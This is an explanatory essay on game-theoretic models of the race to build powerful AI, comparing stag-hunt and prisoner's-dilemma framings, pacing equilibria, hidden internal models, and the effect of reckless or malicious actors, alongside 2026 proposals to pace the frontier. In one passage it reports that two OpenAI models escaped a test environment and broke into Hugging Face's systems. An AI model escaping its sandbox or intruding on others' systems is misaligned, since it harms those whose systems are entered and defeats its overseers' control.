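# Should models of an AI race include actors who never intended to be safe?

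## What do AI race models assume about the people in the race?

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical account of developers who compete to build powerful AI and must choose between speed and safety. Economists and political scientists use such models to work out when competition would push developers into a disaster none of them wants, and whether they could agree to slow down. The approach builds on older economic models of patent races, in which firms spend money to reach an invention first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one of the newest AI race models, draws on patent-race work going back to 1979. AI race models add the chance that the invention is disastrous for everyone, including the firms that lost the race.

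The players in these models are usually two firms or two countries, and all of them would lose from the disaster. Many real people do not fit this description. A company founder may think all talk of danger is nonsense. A ransomware gang wants money and cares little if a hospital loses its computers for a week, and a few groups would welcome mass death. In some race models, careful developers can restrain each other, but it is not clear that this result still holds when such people are included.

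### The parts of a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple, early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level, so a winning team that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

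Most of the assumptions are in the payoffs. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number for how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams both start at total safety. One of them can reduce its precautions slightly and win more often, but it then runs a small risk whenever it wins. If the better chance of winning outweighs that risk, total safety is not an equilibrium. The other team has the same incentive, so safety falls until the added risk from a further cut would cancel out the gain in each team's chances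 of winning. The resulting equilibrium can be terrible for every team.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, and each team chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), with a ceiling of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are only two teams and the enmity is halved, both take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. All the danger in this model comes from teams wanting to beat each other, not from any team being careless to begin with.

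Later models change the details but keep the same basic setup. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can replace people in most mental work) has negative expected value for them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety advances at its own steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

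### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

How hopeful a race model is depends largely on which of two classic games it contains. One is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In the usual picture of an AI race, pausing corresponds to staying silent and racing to confessing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from that picture for the United States and China, in which the two end up sabotaging each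 other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a hunter 4 for hunting deer with a partner, 0 for hunting deer alone and 3 for hunting hare. He also allows a variant in which two hare hunters get in each other's way a little. That variant suits two AI developers, A and B:

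| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative. Pausing together is best, since both avoid the disaster and can still build AI later. Racing while the other pauses is worth a bit less, because it brings the prize but also a real chance of disaster. When both race, each faces the danger and can expect only a share of the prize. Pausing alone is worst, because the rival takes the prize and the disaster may happen anyway.

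This table has two equilibria, one where both developers pause and one where both race. If B pauses, A does best to pause (4 against 3), and if B races, A does best to race (2 against 0). A's choice therefore depends on q, the probability it assigns to B pausing. Pausing is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so pausing is better only if q is above two thirds. If A thinks B is equally likely to pause or race, it expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would much prefer both to pause. Skyrms finds the same caution among his hunters, writing that rational players can cooperate to hunt deer, but "they need a measure of trust to do so".

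If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whatever the other developer does, so trust no longer matters and a developer needs to know only its own payoffs. In a stag hunt, it also has to know something about the other developer. Reckless and malicious actors therefore matter most to the models that end in cooperation.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for whether the real race resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c to a disaster. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. The race is a prisoner's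 dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, and it has the stag hunt's two equilibria when c is larger. For example, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is a quarter, the left-hand side is 2. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does if c is 1, but prefers to hold back as long as the other does if c is 3.

The LessWrong essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* draws the same distinction using probabilities. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view.

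All of this depends on developers' beliefs, which may differ. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand may be playing a prisoner's dilemma while its opponent is playing a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike and leave differing perceptions to future work.

### The assumption that everyone loses

Both games assume that disaster is bad for every player. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) lets players differ widely in how much they value winning, but a catastrophe harms each of them equally. The typical player is therefore a careful developer that would lose from a disaster and would give up some speed to avoid one if its rivals did the same. When such a developer behaves unsafely, competition must be the cause, because the model includes no indifference or malice.

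It is sensible for race models to start with players who want to avoid disaster, because the models can then show how incentives lead such players to cause one anyway. A player who causes a disaster on purpose teaches us little about incentives. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, and their taste for risk alone did not explain their choices. These results are some evidence for the models' account of pressure, but they don't show how someone who would welcome a disaster would play.

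Some modellers say which actors they leave out. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hated each other so much that they preferred a disaster to a rival's victory, but they treat this case as "beyond the scope" of their paper. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative disaster cost, which would make the disaster a benefit, and call it implausible. It is surely implausible for two governments, but it fairly describes the preferences of a group that wants mass death.

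The model of Abraham and colleagues includes misuse only indirectly. Its cost c covers, among other things, people using AI to make biological weapons or cyberweapons, but no player in the model chooses to do so. The cost arises if either country accelerates and not if both hold back, so in the model two careful governments are enough to prevent it. In reality, their care might not stop a terrorist. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) comes closer to including a malicious player. It mentions in passing that a development team might be a military or terrorist organisation, which could use its technology in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

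### Who is missing

The missing actors differ in whether they build AI models at the frontier, meaning the capability of the strongest models in existence, or only use models that others have built. They also differ in whether they disregard harm or seek to cause it.

| | Disregards harm | Seeks harm |
|---|---|---|
| Builds frontier models | Reckless developer | Armed group with its own frontier programme |
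| Only uses models | Careless user | Profit-seeking criminal, mass-casualty terrorist |

The reckless developer gives safety no weight, whatever its rivals do. Its leaders may think the risk is imaginary, or think it is real and accept it, so they need not be wicked. They might well die in the disaster too, but that does not change their choices. A race model should include such a developer as a player, with payoffs different from those in the stag hunt table.

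Criminals and terrorists are malicious actors, meaning they want to use AI to do harm, for profit or for its own sake. Most are also non-state actors, people or groups that are not a government and do not act for one. Profit-seeking criminals are the milder case. An extortion gang needs victims who can still pay and banks that still work, so it has its own reasons to dislike a catastrophe, though it leaves prevention to others. A terrorist who seeks mass casualties wants the outcome that race models count as a loss for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who warn that AI could enable states or non-state actors to invent new biological weapons. "Race" is an odd word for what the gang and the terrorist are doing, because neither has to be first. Either can use an old AI model if it is good enough for the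 job.

A state-backed group is a borderline case. Hackers who work for a government may behave like a criminal gang, even stealing for money, but their sponsor has cities and an economy to lose. Other governments can threaten the sponsor or bargain with it, which they cannot do with a terrorist cell. The sponsor may also be one of the two countries in the model. How much it controls the group is often unclear, so an analyst can reasonably count the group as part of a player or as a separate actor.

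### Never safe, or lapsed under pressure

A careful developer that lapses under pressure can look just like one that never intended to be safe. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which some players always follow safety procedures, some never do, and a conditional type starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. When a conditional player faces one that is never safe, it follows safety procedures in the first round and skips them in every later round, so an observer who starts watching after the first round can't tell the two apart.

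Even these never-safe players abandon their strategy when it becomes too risky, whereas a truly reckless developer would carry on. They can lose everything in a setback they cause, and players in the model imitate more successful strategies, so the never-safe strategy disappears when Han and colleagues make a setback likely enough.

Outsiders have the same trouble with actual companies, because both kinds can blame their rivals and only one kind is telling the truth. Firms also do much of the relevant work out of sight, since they have internal capabilities that they have not yet released, a gap that Fudenberg and Koh include in their model. Watching what a developer does once its rivals slow down would help tell the two kinds apart, but nobody can do this while everyone is racing. Somebody has to risk pausing alone, which has a payoff of 0 in the table, or find a way to make promises checkable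 before anyone stops.

These assumptions affect policy, because assurance that rivals are being careful can stop a careful developer from neglecting safety under pressure but won't change a developer that is indifferent to safety. If nearly everyone who matters is a careful developer under pressure, the sensible course is to agree to slow down. That is the hope behind the 2026 proposals for pacing the frontier, which means deliberately limiting how fast it advances so that safety work can keep up. If some rivals will never slow down, careful developers may have reason to go faster so that the reckless don't get there first. And if the worst harm would come from people who only use AI, the speed of the leaders may matter less than controlling access to powerful models, the chips to train them, or the trained parameters needed to run them. The threat from terrorists can be used to argue for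 going faster as well as for controls, although a faster frontier also means that more capable models eventually reach terrorists.

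## When can careful developers agree to slow down?

Two developers that both fear disaster can agree to slow down without anyone forcing them, if the danger is large enough compared with the prize. The August 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the simplest estimate of how large the danger must be, using only three numbers.

### How likely does disaster have to be?

Suppose winning the race is worth W to a developer and a disaster costs it D, and let q now stand for the chance that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. If nobody builds, nothing happens and both developers get 0. A developer that builds while its rival pauses wins with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster with probability q, so it can expect (1 − q)W − qD. If that is less than 0, it does better to keep pausing. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium when

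q > W / (W + D)

If D is 9W, the threshold is W / 10W, the 10% mentioned earlier. When the chance of losing control is 5%, a developer expects to gain 0.95W − 0.45W = 0.5W by breaking the pause, so it builds. When the chance is 20%, it expects 0.8W − 1.8W = −W, a loss, so it keeps to the pause.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He is right under this formula only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash also worried about how terrible losing the race would be, but that does not affect the threshold, because a developer cannot lose to a rival that has paused.

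How bad it is to lose affects how much a developer must trust its rival before pausing. As in any stag hunt, it is also an equilibrium for both developers to race. In the essay's basic version, losing is as bad as winning is good, and two racers have equal chances of winning. Pausing is then the better choice only if the developer thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above (1 − q)W / qD. If D is 9W, that threshold is 11% when q is 50%, 44% when q is 20%, and 90% when q is 11%. So an agreement becomes possible once q passes 10%, but when q is only just above 10%, each developer must be nearly certain that the other will pause.

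The evidence that real developers are past the threshold is weaker than the essay makes it out to be. The essay points out that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who owns its rival xAI, have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably non-negligible. But 10% is right at the threshold when D is 9W, and "not zero" could be far below it. The prize may also be larger than it looks. A commenter on the essay observed that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The essay's author doubted that government leaders think this way, but allowed that the heads of AI companies might.

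### A race that goes on for years

Developers can slow down a little, wait for a rival or start again, but a model with a single choice between pausing and racing leaves these options out. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes them. Each of its two firms chooses a speed from 0 to 1, which sets how fast its capability grows. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that alignment research and institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed speed g. If g is 1/2, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm racing at full speed.

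Once the leading firm is above the threshold, the risk of disaster stays constant or rises as the leader gets further ahead. Even if developers pause, a model above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. If α = 2 and β = 1, two firms racing side by side multiply their profits by about 2.7 in each unit of time. If both instead stay exactly level with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they multiply their profits by about 1.65 and run no risk.

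Whether the firms race or pace depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. When the risk above the threshold is constant, the effective hazard is simply that risk, as a rate per unit of time. When the risk rises with the leader's distance above safety, it is the constant rate that would make endless racing equally valuable. Their main theorem divides the possibilities into three ranges:

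| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing by both at all times |

The term 1 − g, which appears in both cutoffs, is how much faster a racing firm moves than one that keeps level with safety. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together. A hazard of 0.5 means that in each unit of time there is a 39% chance of disaster and a 61% chance that the firms survive. Multiplying the 2.7 from racing by 61% gives 1.65, the same as from pacing. With any smaller hazard, a firm prefers endless racing to endless pacing. It can also secure at least the value of endless racing whatever its rival does, so no promise from the rival will persuade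 it to slow down.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt, and both prefer the outcome in which they both pace. A leader that slows down alone gives up its lead and gains only a short period of safety. In one worked example, a leader that tries this against a rival that always races ends up slightly worse off than if it had not slowed down.

The upper cutoff is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing from full speed to g while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to race. In the example, the hazard must be above 1.0, which corresponds to a 63% chance of disaster per unit of time.

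The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much danger two self-interested firms might accept. With a hazard of 0.4, they would race despite a one in three chance of disaster in every unit of time, partly because they care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier, since firms that keep level with safety then give up less growth. If g rises from 1/2 to 0.8 and the risk above the threshold is constant, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Funding safety research can therefore make an agreement more attractive as well as making AI safer. If the risk grows as firms pull further ahead of safety, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, because the risk is highest late in the race.

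In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader moves more slowly to let it catch up. In one example, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. The leader advances at speed 1/2 and the follower at speed 1. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and from then on both advance at speed 1/2.

This does not work from every starting point. Firms already far above the threshold keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started earlier, because waiting for safety would take too long and the risk of disaster would continue during the wait.

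Firms can also keep each other pacing with the threat that both will race forever once either breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this arrangement can hold if and only if each firm values permanent pacing at least as much as permanent racing.

### Models that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has been able to see the other's progress immediately. To allow for unreleased internal models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival.

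A firm can now cheat for the whole delay before its rival notices. It moves at speed 1 instead of g, so by the time the rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. With g at 1/2 and a delay of 0.4, the lead is 0.2. The rival can start racing but cannot catch up, so the cheating firm keeps earning about 22% more than it would in a level race until a disaster happens, or forever if none does.

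Below the lower cutoff no firm paces, and above the upper one firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is. Between the cutoffs, if the risk always stays below the upper one, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. If firms discount the future at a rate of 3, the value in several of the paper's examples, and the risk above the threshold is a constant 0.9, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.6 units of time. At a risk of 0.6, it is under 0.1. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most where the case for pacing is already weak.

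Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having outside evaluators work inside the company, such as staff from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which assesses the risks of frontier models. If rivals learn of a new internal model while its developer is still building it, the developer gains little from cheating.

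### From models to a proposal

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five factors that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety. The first is high trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs: a shared upside (companies gain a lot if they all cooperate), low exposure (a company loses little if it cooperates alone), low advantage (a company gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival) and a shared downside (every company does badly if none cooperates).

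In a stag hunt with the payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 used earlier, a developer pauses only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above two thirds. If the payoff for pausing alone rose from 0 to 1, perhaps because a government compensated the developer, that threshold would fall to one half. Lowering the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race would have the same effect. Companies that don't trust each other enough to pause may therefore still be able to change the payoffs so that they need less trust.

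By the summer of 2026, the practical obstacle to slowing down was trust. On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress in AI that automates AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, the kind of knowledge that stag hunters lack.

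The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted to be able to slow down later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Most of them apparently did not want to stop. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The press described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the more pessimistic of the two games, as in Axios' headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

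In September came a more definite plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He did not propose to halt training. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment research. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

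1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
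3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step resembles the remedy that Fudenberg and Koh recommend for hidden models, and Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. He also thinks the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Similarly, the firms in the pacing equilibrium race while they are below the safety threshold and slow down only when they reach it.

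In the model, the leader lets its rival catch up, whereas Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" and would preserve the American lead. Companies and countries that are behind have less reason to accept such a deal. The offer is also weaker evidence of good intentions, since a company that cared only about profit might want everybody to slow down while it was ahead. Karpf (2026) raised roughly this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gives something up whether or not they follow.

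Altman quickly responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Gupta (2026) in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*. Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that all of them use, had come out against slowing down. In China, pacing was called a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

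In a stag hunt, public endorsements of a joint pause are some evidence that developers would slow down, because a developer that prefers a joint pause has no reason to lie about it. They are much weaker evidence if any of the companies is in a prisoner's dilemma, because that company gains by promising to slow down and racing anyway, and its endorsement would look the same as a sincere one.

### Those who do not join

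The employees' letter has no provision for companies or countries that stay out of a slowdown. Its signatories ask for the means to slow down but do not specify who would have to use them.

Amodei also calls on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and rules for pacing. Unlike a voluntary agreement, such a law could also bind a reckless American developer.

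American law does not bind China. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict the technology that Chinese developers can buy. In the terms of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, export controls lower exposure, because a careful developer loses less by pausing without Chinese developers if they are slower. But Amodei said in December that he would support a complete pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

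The three steps apply to companies at the frontier and to governments. Criminals and terrorists who only use AI have no frontier programme to slow down. Pacing affects them indirectly, by changing what the companies release and when.

### Where the models need the rival to fear disaster

The threshold W / (W + D) has to hold for each developer, using that developer's own W and D. However frightened one developer is, the pause will not last unless its rival's D is large enough too. For a rival with a D of 0, the threshold is W / W, or 100%, so that rival will break the pause unless it is certain to lose control of its AI.

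Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model fear a permanent race because the model assumes that a disaster ends both firms' profits. That fear can hold them to an agreement to pace if they threaten to race forever once anyone breaks it. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of a firm's starting profit. Permanent racing is worth only 0.34 if the hazard is 0.9, so a firm that takes the disaster into account would rather keep to the agreement. A firm that ignored the disaster would value permanent racing at 0.50 and prefer it to pacing, so the threat couldn't deter it.

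Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance of disaster also depends on the rival's fear. In their argument, one firm pauses and lets the other decide how far to go. The pausing firm is guaranteed a minimum payoff only because the other firm would lose its own profits in a disaster, and so has a selfish reason to take care that protects them both.

Of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's five factors, shared downside is the one that relies on the same assumption that developers care about avoiding disaster, because it requires both companies to do badly when neither cooperates. Evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals how fast it is moving, but they could not make its leaders care about a disaster.

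## What changes when one developer does not care about safety?

A developer that gives safety no weight adds its own risk to the race. Its careful rivals may also find that holding back no longer makes anyone safer and only loses them the race. The size of this effect depends mostly on whether the reckless developer can keep up with them.

### The least careful player sets the risk

In Polborn's April 2025 model, every player develops a version of the same risky technology and chooses how loosely to restrain it, up to no restraint at all. There may be a threshold of looseness that nobody knows, and if any player goes past it, a catastrophe hits everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest choice.

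If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restraints help because they make the technology more powerful. A player that chooses looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α, where α now measures how decisive an advantage is. With two players and an α of 3, a player twice as loose as the other wins eight times out of nine. Winning is worth π, surviving without winning is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to every player. A player with a π of 0.1 thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

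In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of problem a weakest-link problem. Suppose several farmers each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall. The lowest stretch decides whether the fields flood, so building any other stretch higher is wasted effort. Hirshleifer found that people contribute considerably more in such cases than they usually do to a shared good. A farmer who neglects his stretch can't count on his neighbours to make up for it, and Polborn's players have the same reason to be careful. Unlike the farmers, though, they are also competing for a prize that tends to go to whoever takes the least care.

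Competition leads all players to the same level of looseness. A player that is more restrained than the loosest one can loosen to match it, which improves its chance of winning without adding to the risk. It benefits from doing so if it wants the prize at all. Once the players are level, the one with the highest π has the most to gain from loosening further, so the common level depends only on that player's preferences.

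Polborn gives an example in which the risk rises in a straight line with looseness. The lowest risk that N players can sustain is then

risk = 1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

where π is the highest valuation among them. Take two players and an α of 3. If the more reckless player has a π of 0.1, the long fraction comes to 14 and the risk is one in fifteen, or about 7%. If its π is 1, the fraction comes to 2 and the risk is 33%. The other player may still have a π of 0.1. It now runs a one in three risk of catastrophe for a prize it hardly wants, because holding back alone would lower its chance of winning and leave the risk at 33%.

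Even these figures are optimistic, because they describe the best equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody shows any restraint, since a player that showed restraint alone would gain no safety. Polborn mentions Hirshleifer's view that the best equilibrium is the natural one to settle on, and adds that players would reach it if they moved one after another.

The risk can also be high without a reckless player. If both players have a π of 0.1 but α is 30 instead of 3, so that a small advantage nearly decides the contest, the formula gives a risk of 42%. Polborn proves that if α is large enough, all players abandon all restraint, however small the prize is to them compared with the catastrophe. An outsider who sees a race with no restraint therefore can't conclude that somebody in it is reckless.

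### More players, or worse ones

One would expect more competitors to make things worse, as more factories on a river make more pollution. Polborn finds the opposite for players who value winning no more than they fear catastrophe. The formula gives these risks when α is 3:

| Highest π | Two players | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 29% |
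| 5 | 52% | 56% | 55% |

With more rivals, a slightly more powerful technology is less likely to turn a loss into a win, so players gain less from loosening safety. A catastrophe remains about as bad for each player, because it kills that player regardless of how many others die. But each player's expected share of the prize also shrinks as rivals are added, so each has less to lose. If π is above 1, having less to lose can outweigh the smaller gain from loosening safety, and a third player makes the race more dangerous, as in the bottom row.

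Polborn considers a π of 1 or less a mild assumption. A player with a π of exactly 1 would be indifferent between carrying on safely with no prize and tossing a coin for either the prize or the end of the world. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse the coin toss.

The result also assumes that the highest π stays fixed as the number of players grows, which is probably not true in real life. Suppose two players with a π of 0.1 face a 6.7% risk. If a third player with the same π joins them, the risk falls to 6.1%. If the newcomer has a π of 1, the risk rises to 33%. Each new entrant might be less careful than anyone already in the race, and that would raise the risk much more than another careful competitor would lower it.

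In Polborn's 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms has no such benefit. It shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. In Polborn's 2025 model, a cautious developer gives up only power in the final contest, while in the 2026 model firms have to spend money and staff time on safety that could have made them faster.

In the 2026 model, a firm might also join a race that it expects to end badly, because it would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out. Firms therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. According to the same article, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. By the same reasoning, competitors should speed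 up if everyone knows that one firm will never slow down, although the article does not discuss that case.

### A developer that ignores disaster altogether

In Polborn's model, even the most reckless player, who cares only about winning, dislikes catastrophe because it would destroy the prize. With two players and an α of 3, the risk would therefore be 60%, not 100%, even if that player's π were infinite.

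A small extension, not in Polborn's paper, lets the model represent a truly indifferent developer. Suppose one player ignores catastrophe entirely, including the loss of the prize, perhaps because its leaders think the danger is imaginary. Its payoff then depends only on its chance of winning, which always rises with looseness, so it goes to the ceiling. The risk is then at its maximum whatever the others do, so each of them can improve its own chance of winning by loosening without adding any risk, and they all go to the ceiling too. This outcome was one equilibrium among several before, but is now the only one. If the ceiling carries a 90% risk, two careful players who could have kept the risk at 7% end up at 90% once the indifferent player joins them.

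This requires the indifferent player to compete at the frontier. Suppose instead that it lacks the chips or talent to build anything powerful, so that even with no restraint it cannot get above some cap on the scale. If the cap is half the level that two careful players with a π of 0.1 would choose anyway, the careful players still settle on a risk of 6.7%, to one decimal place. The indifferent player goes to its cap, but the careful players' choice is still the loosest, and the indifferent player's small chance of winning barely affects what they have to gain. If the cap is higher than the careful players' own level, they loosen until they reach it, so a cap that corresponds to a 20% risk would give everyone a 20% risk. In this model, then, a reckless developer does as much harm as its capability allows, and almost none if it is well behind.

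The conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that only the riskiest choice matters. That assumption suits Polborn's opening example, the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Either a bomb of a given size would do that or it wouldn't, so a second, smaller bomb would add no danger. AI may be different. If two developers each had a separate 50% chance of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one would do so would be 75%. A careful developer that cut its own chance to zero would lower the total to 50%, even if its rival stayed reckless. Polborn also discusses a version in which players have to pay for more powerful technology. Players who want the prize much less than the others may then stay below the top level, so the keenest player no longer causes everyone to choose it.

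It is not clear how common real indifference is. Polborn quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. Speer was not a neutral witness, but if he was right, even Hitler was not indifferent to destroying the world. Leaders who don't believe in the danger are probably more common than leaders who believe in it and don't mind, and they have the same effect on the model. They might change their minds if the evidence improved, which would turn them back into ordinary players with a high π.

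### How much safety can a leader afford?

A careful developer is in a better position when it is ahead of a reckless rival than when the two are level. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which quantifies this advantage, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so a leader can use its lead to take precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model for teams that know each other's skill. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1.

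Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, so that a careful rival minds losing half as much as it minds a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival would have to lower its own to 0.3 to win, and its expected payoff from winning would be 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to lower its safety level. If the leader chose 0.7, the rival could get 0.4 by winning and only 0.35 by losing, so it would undercut the leader.

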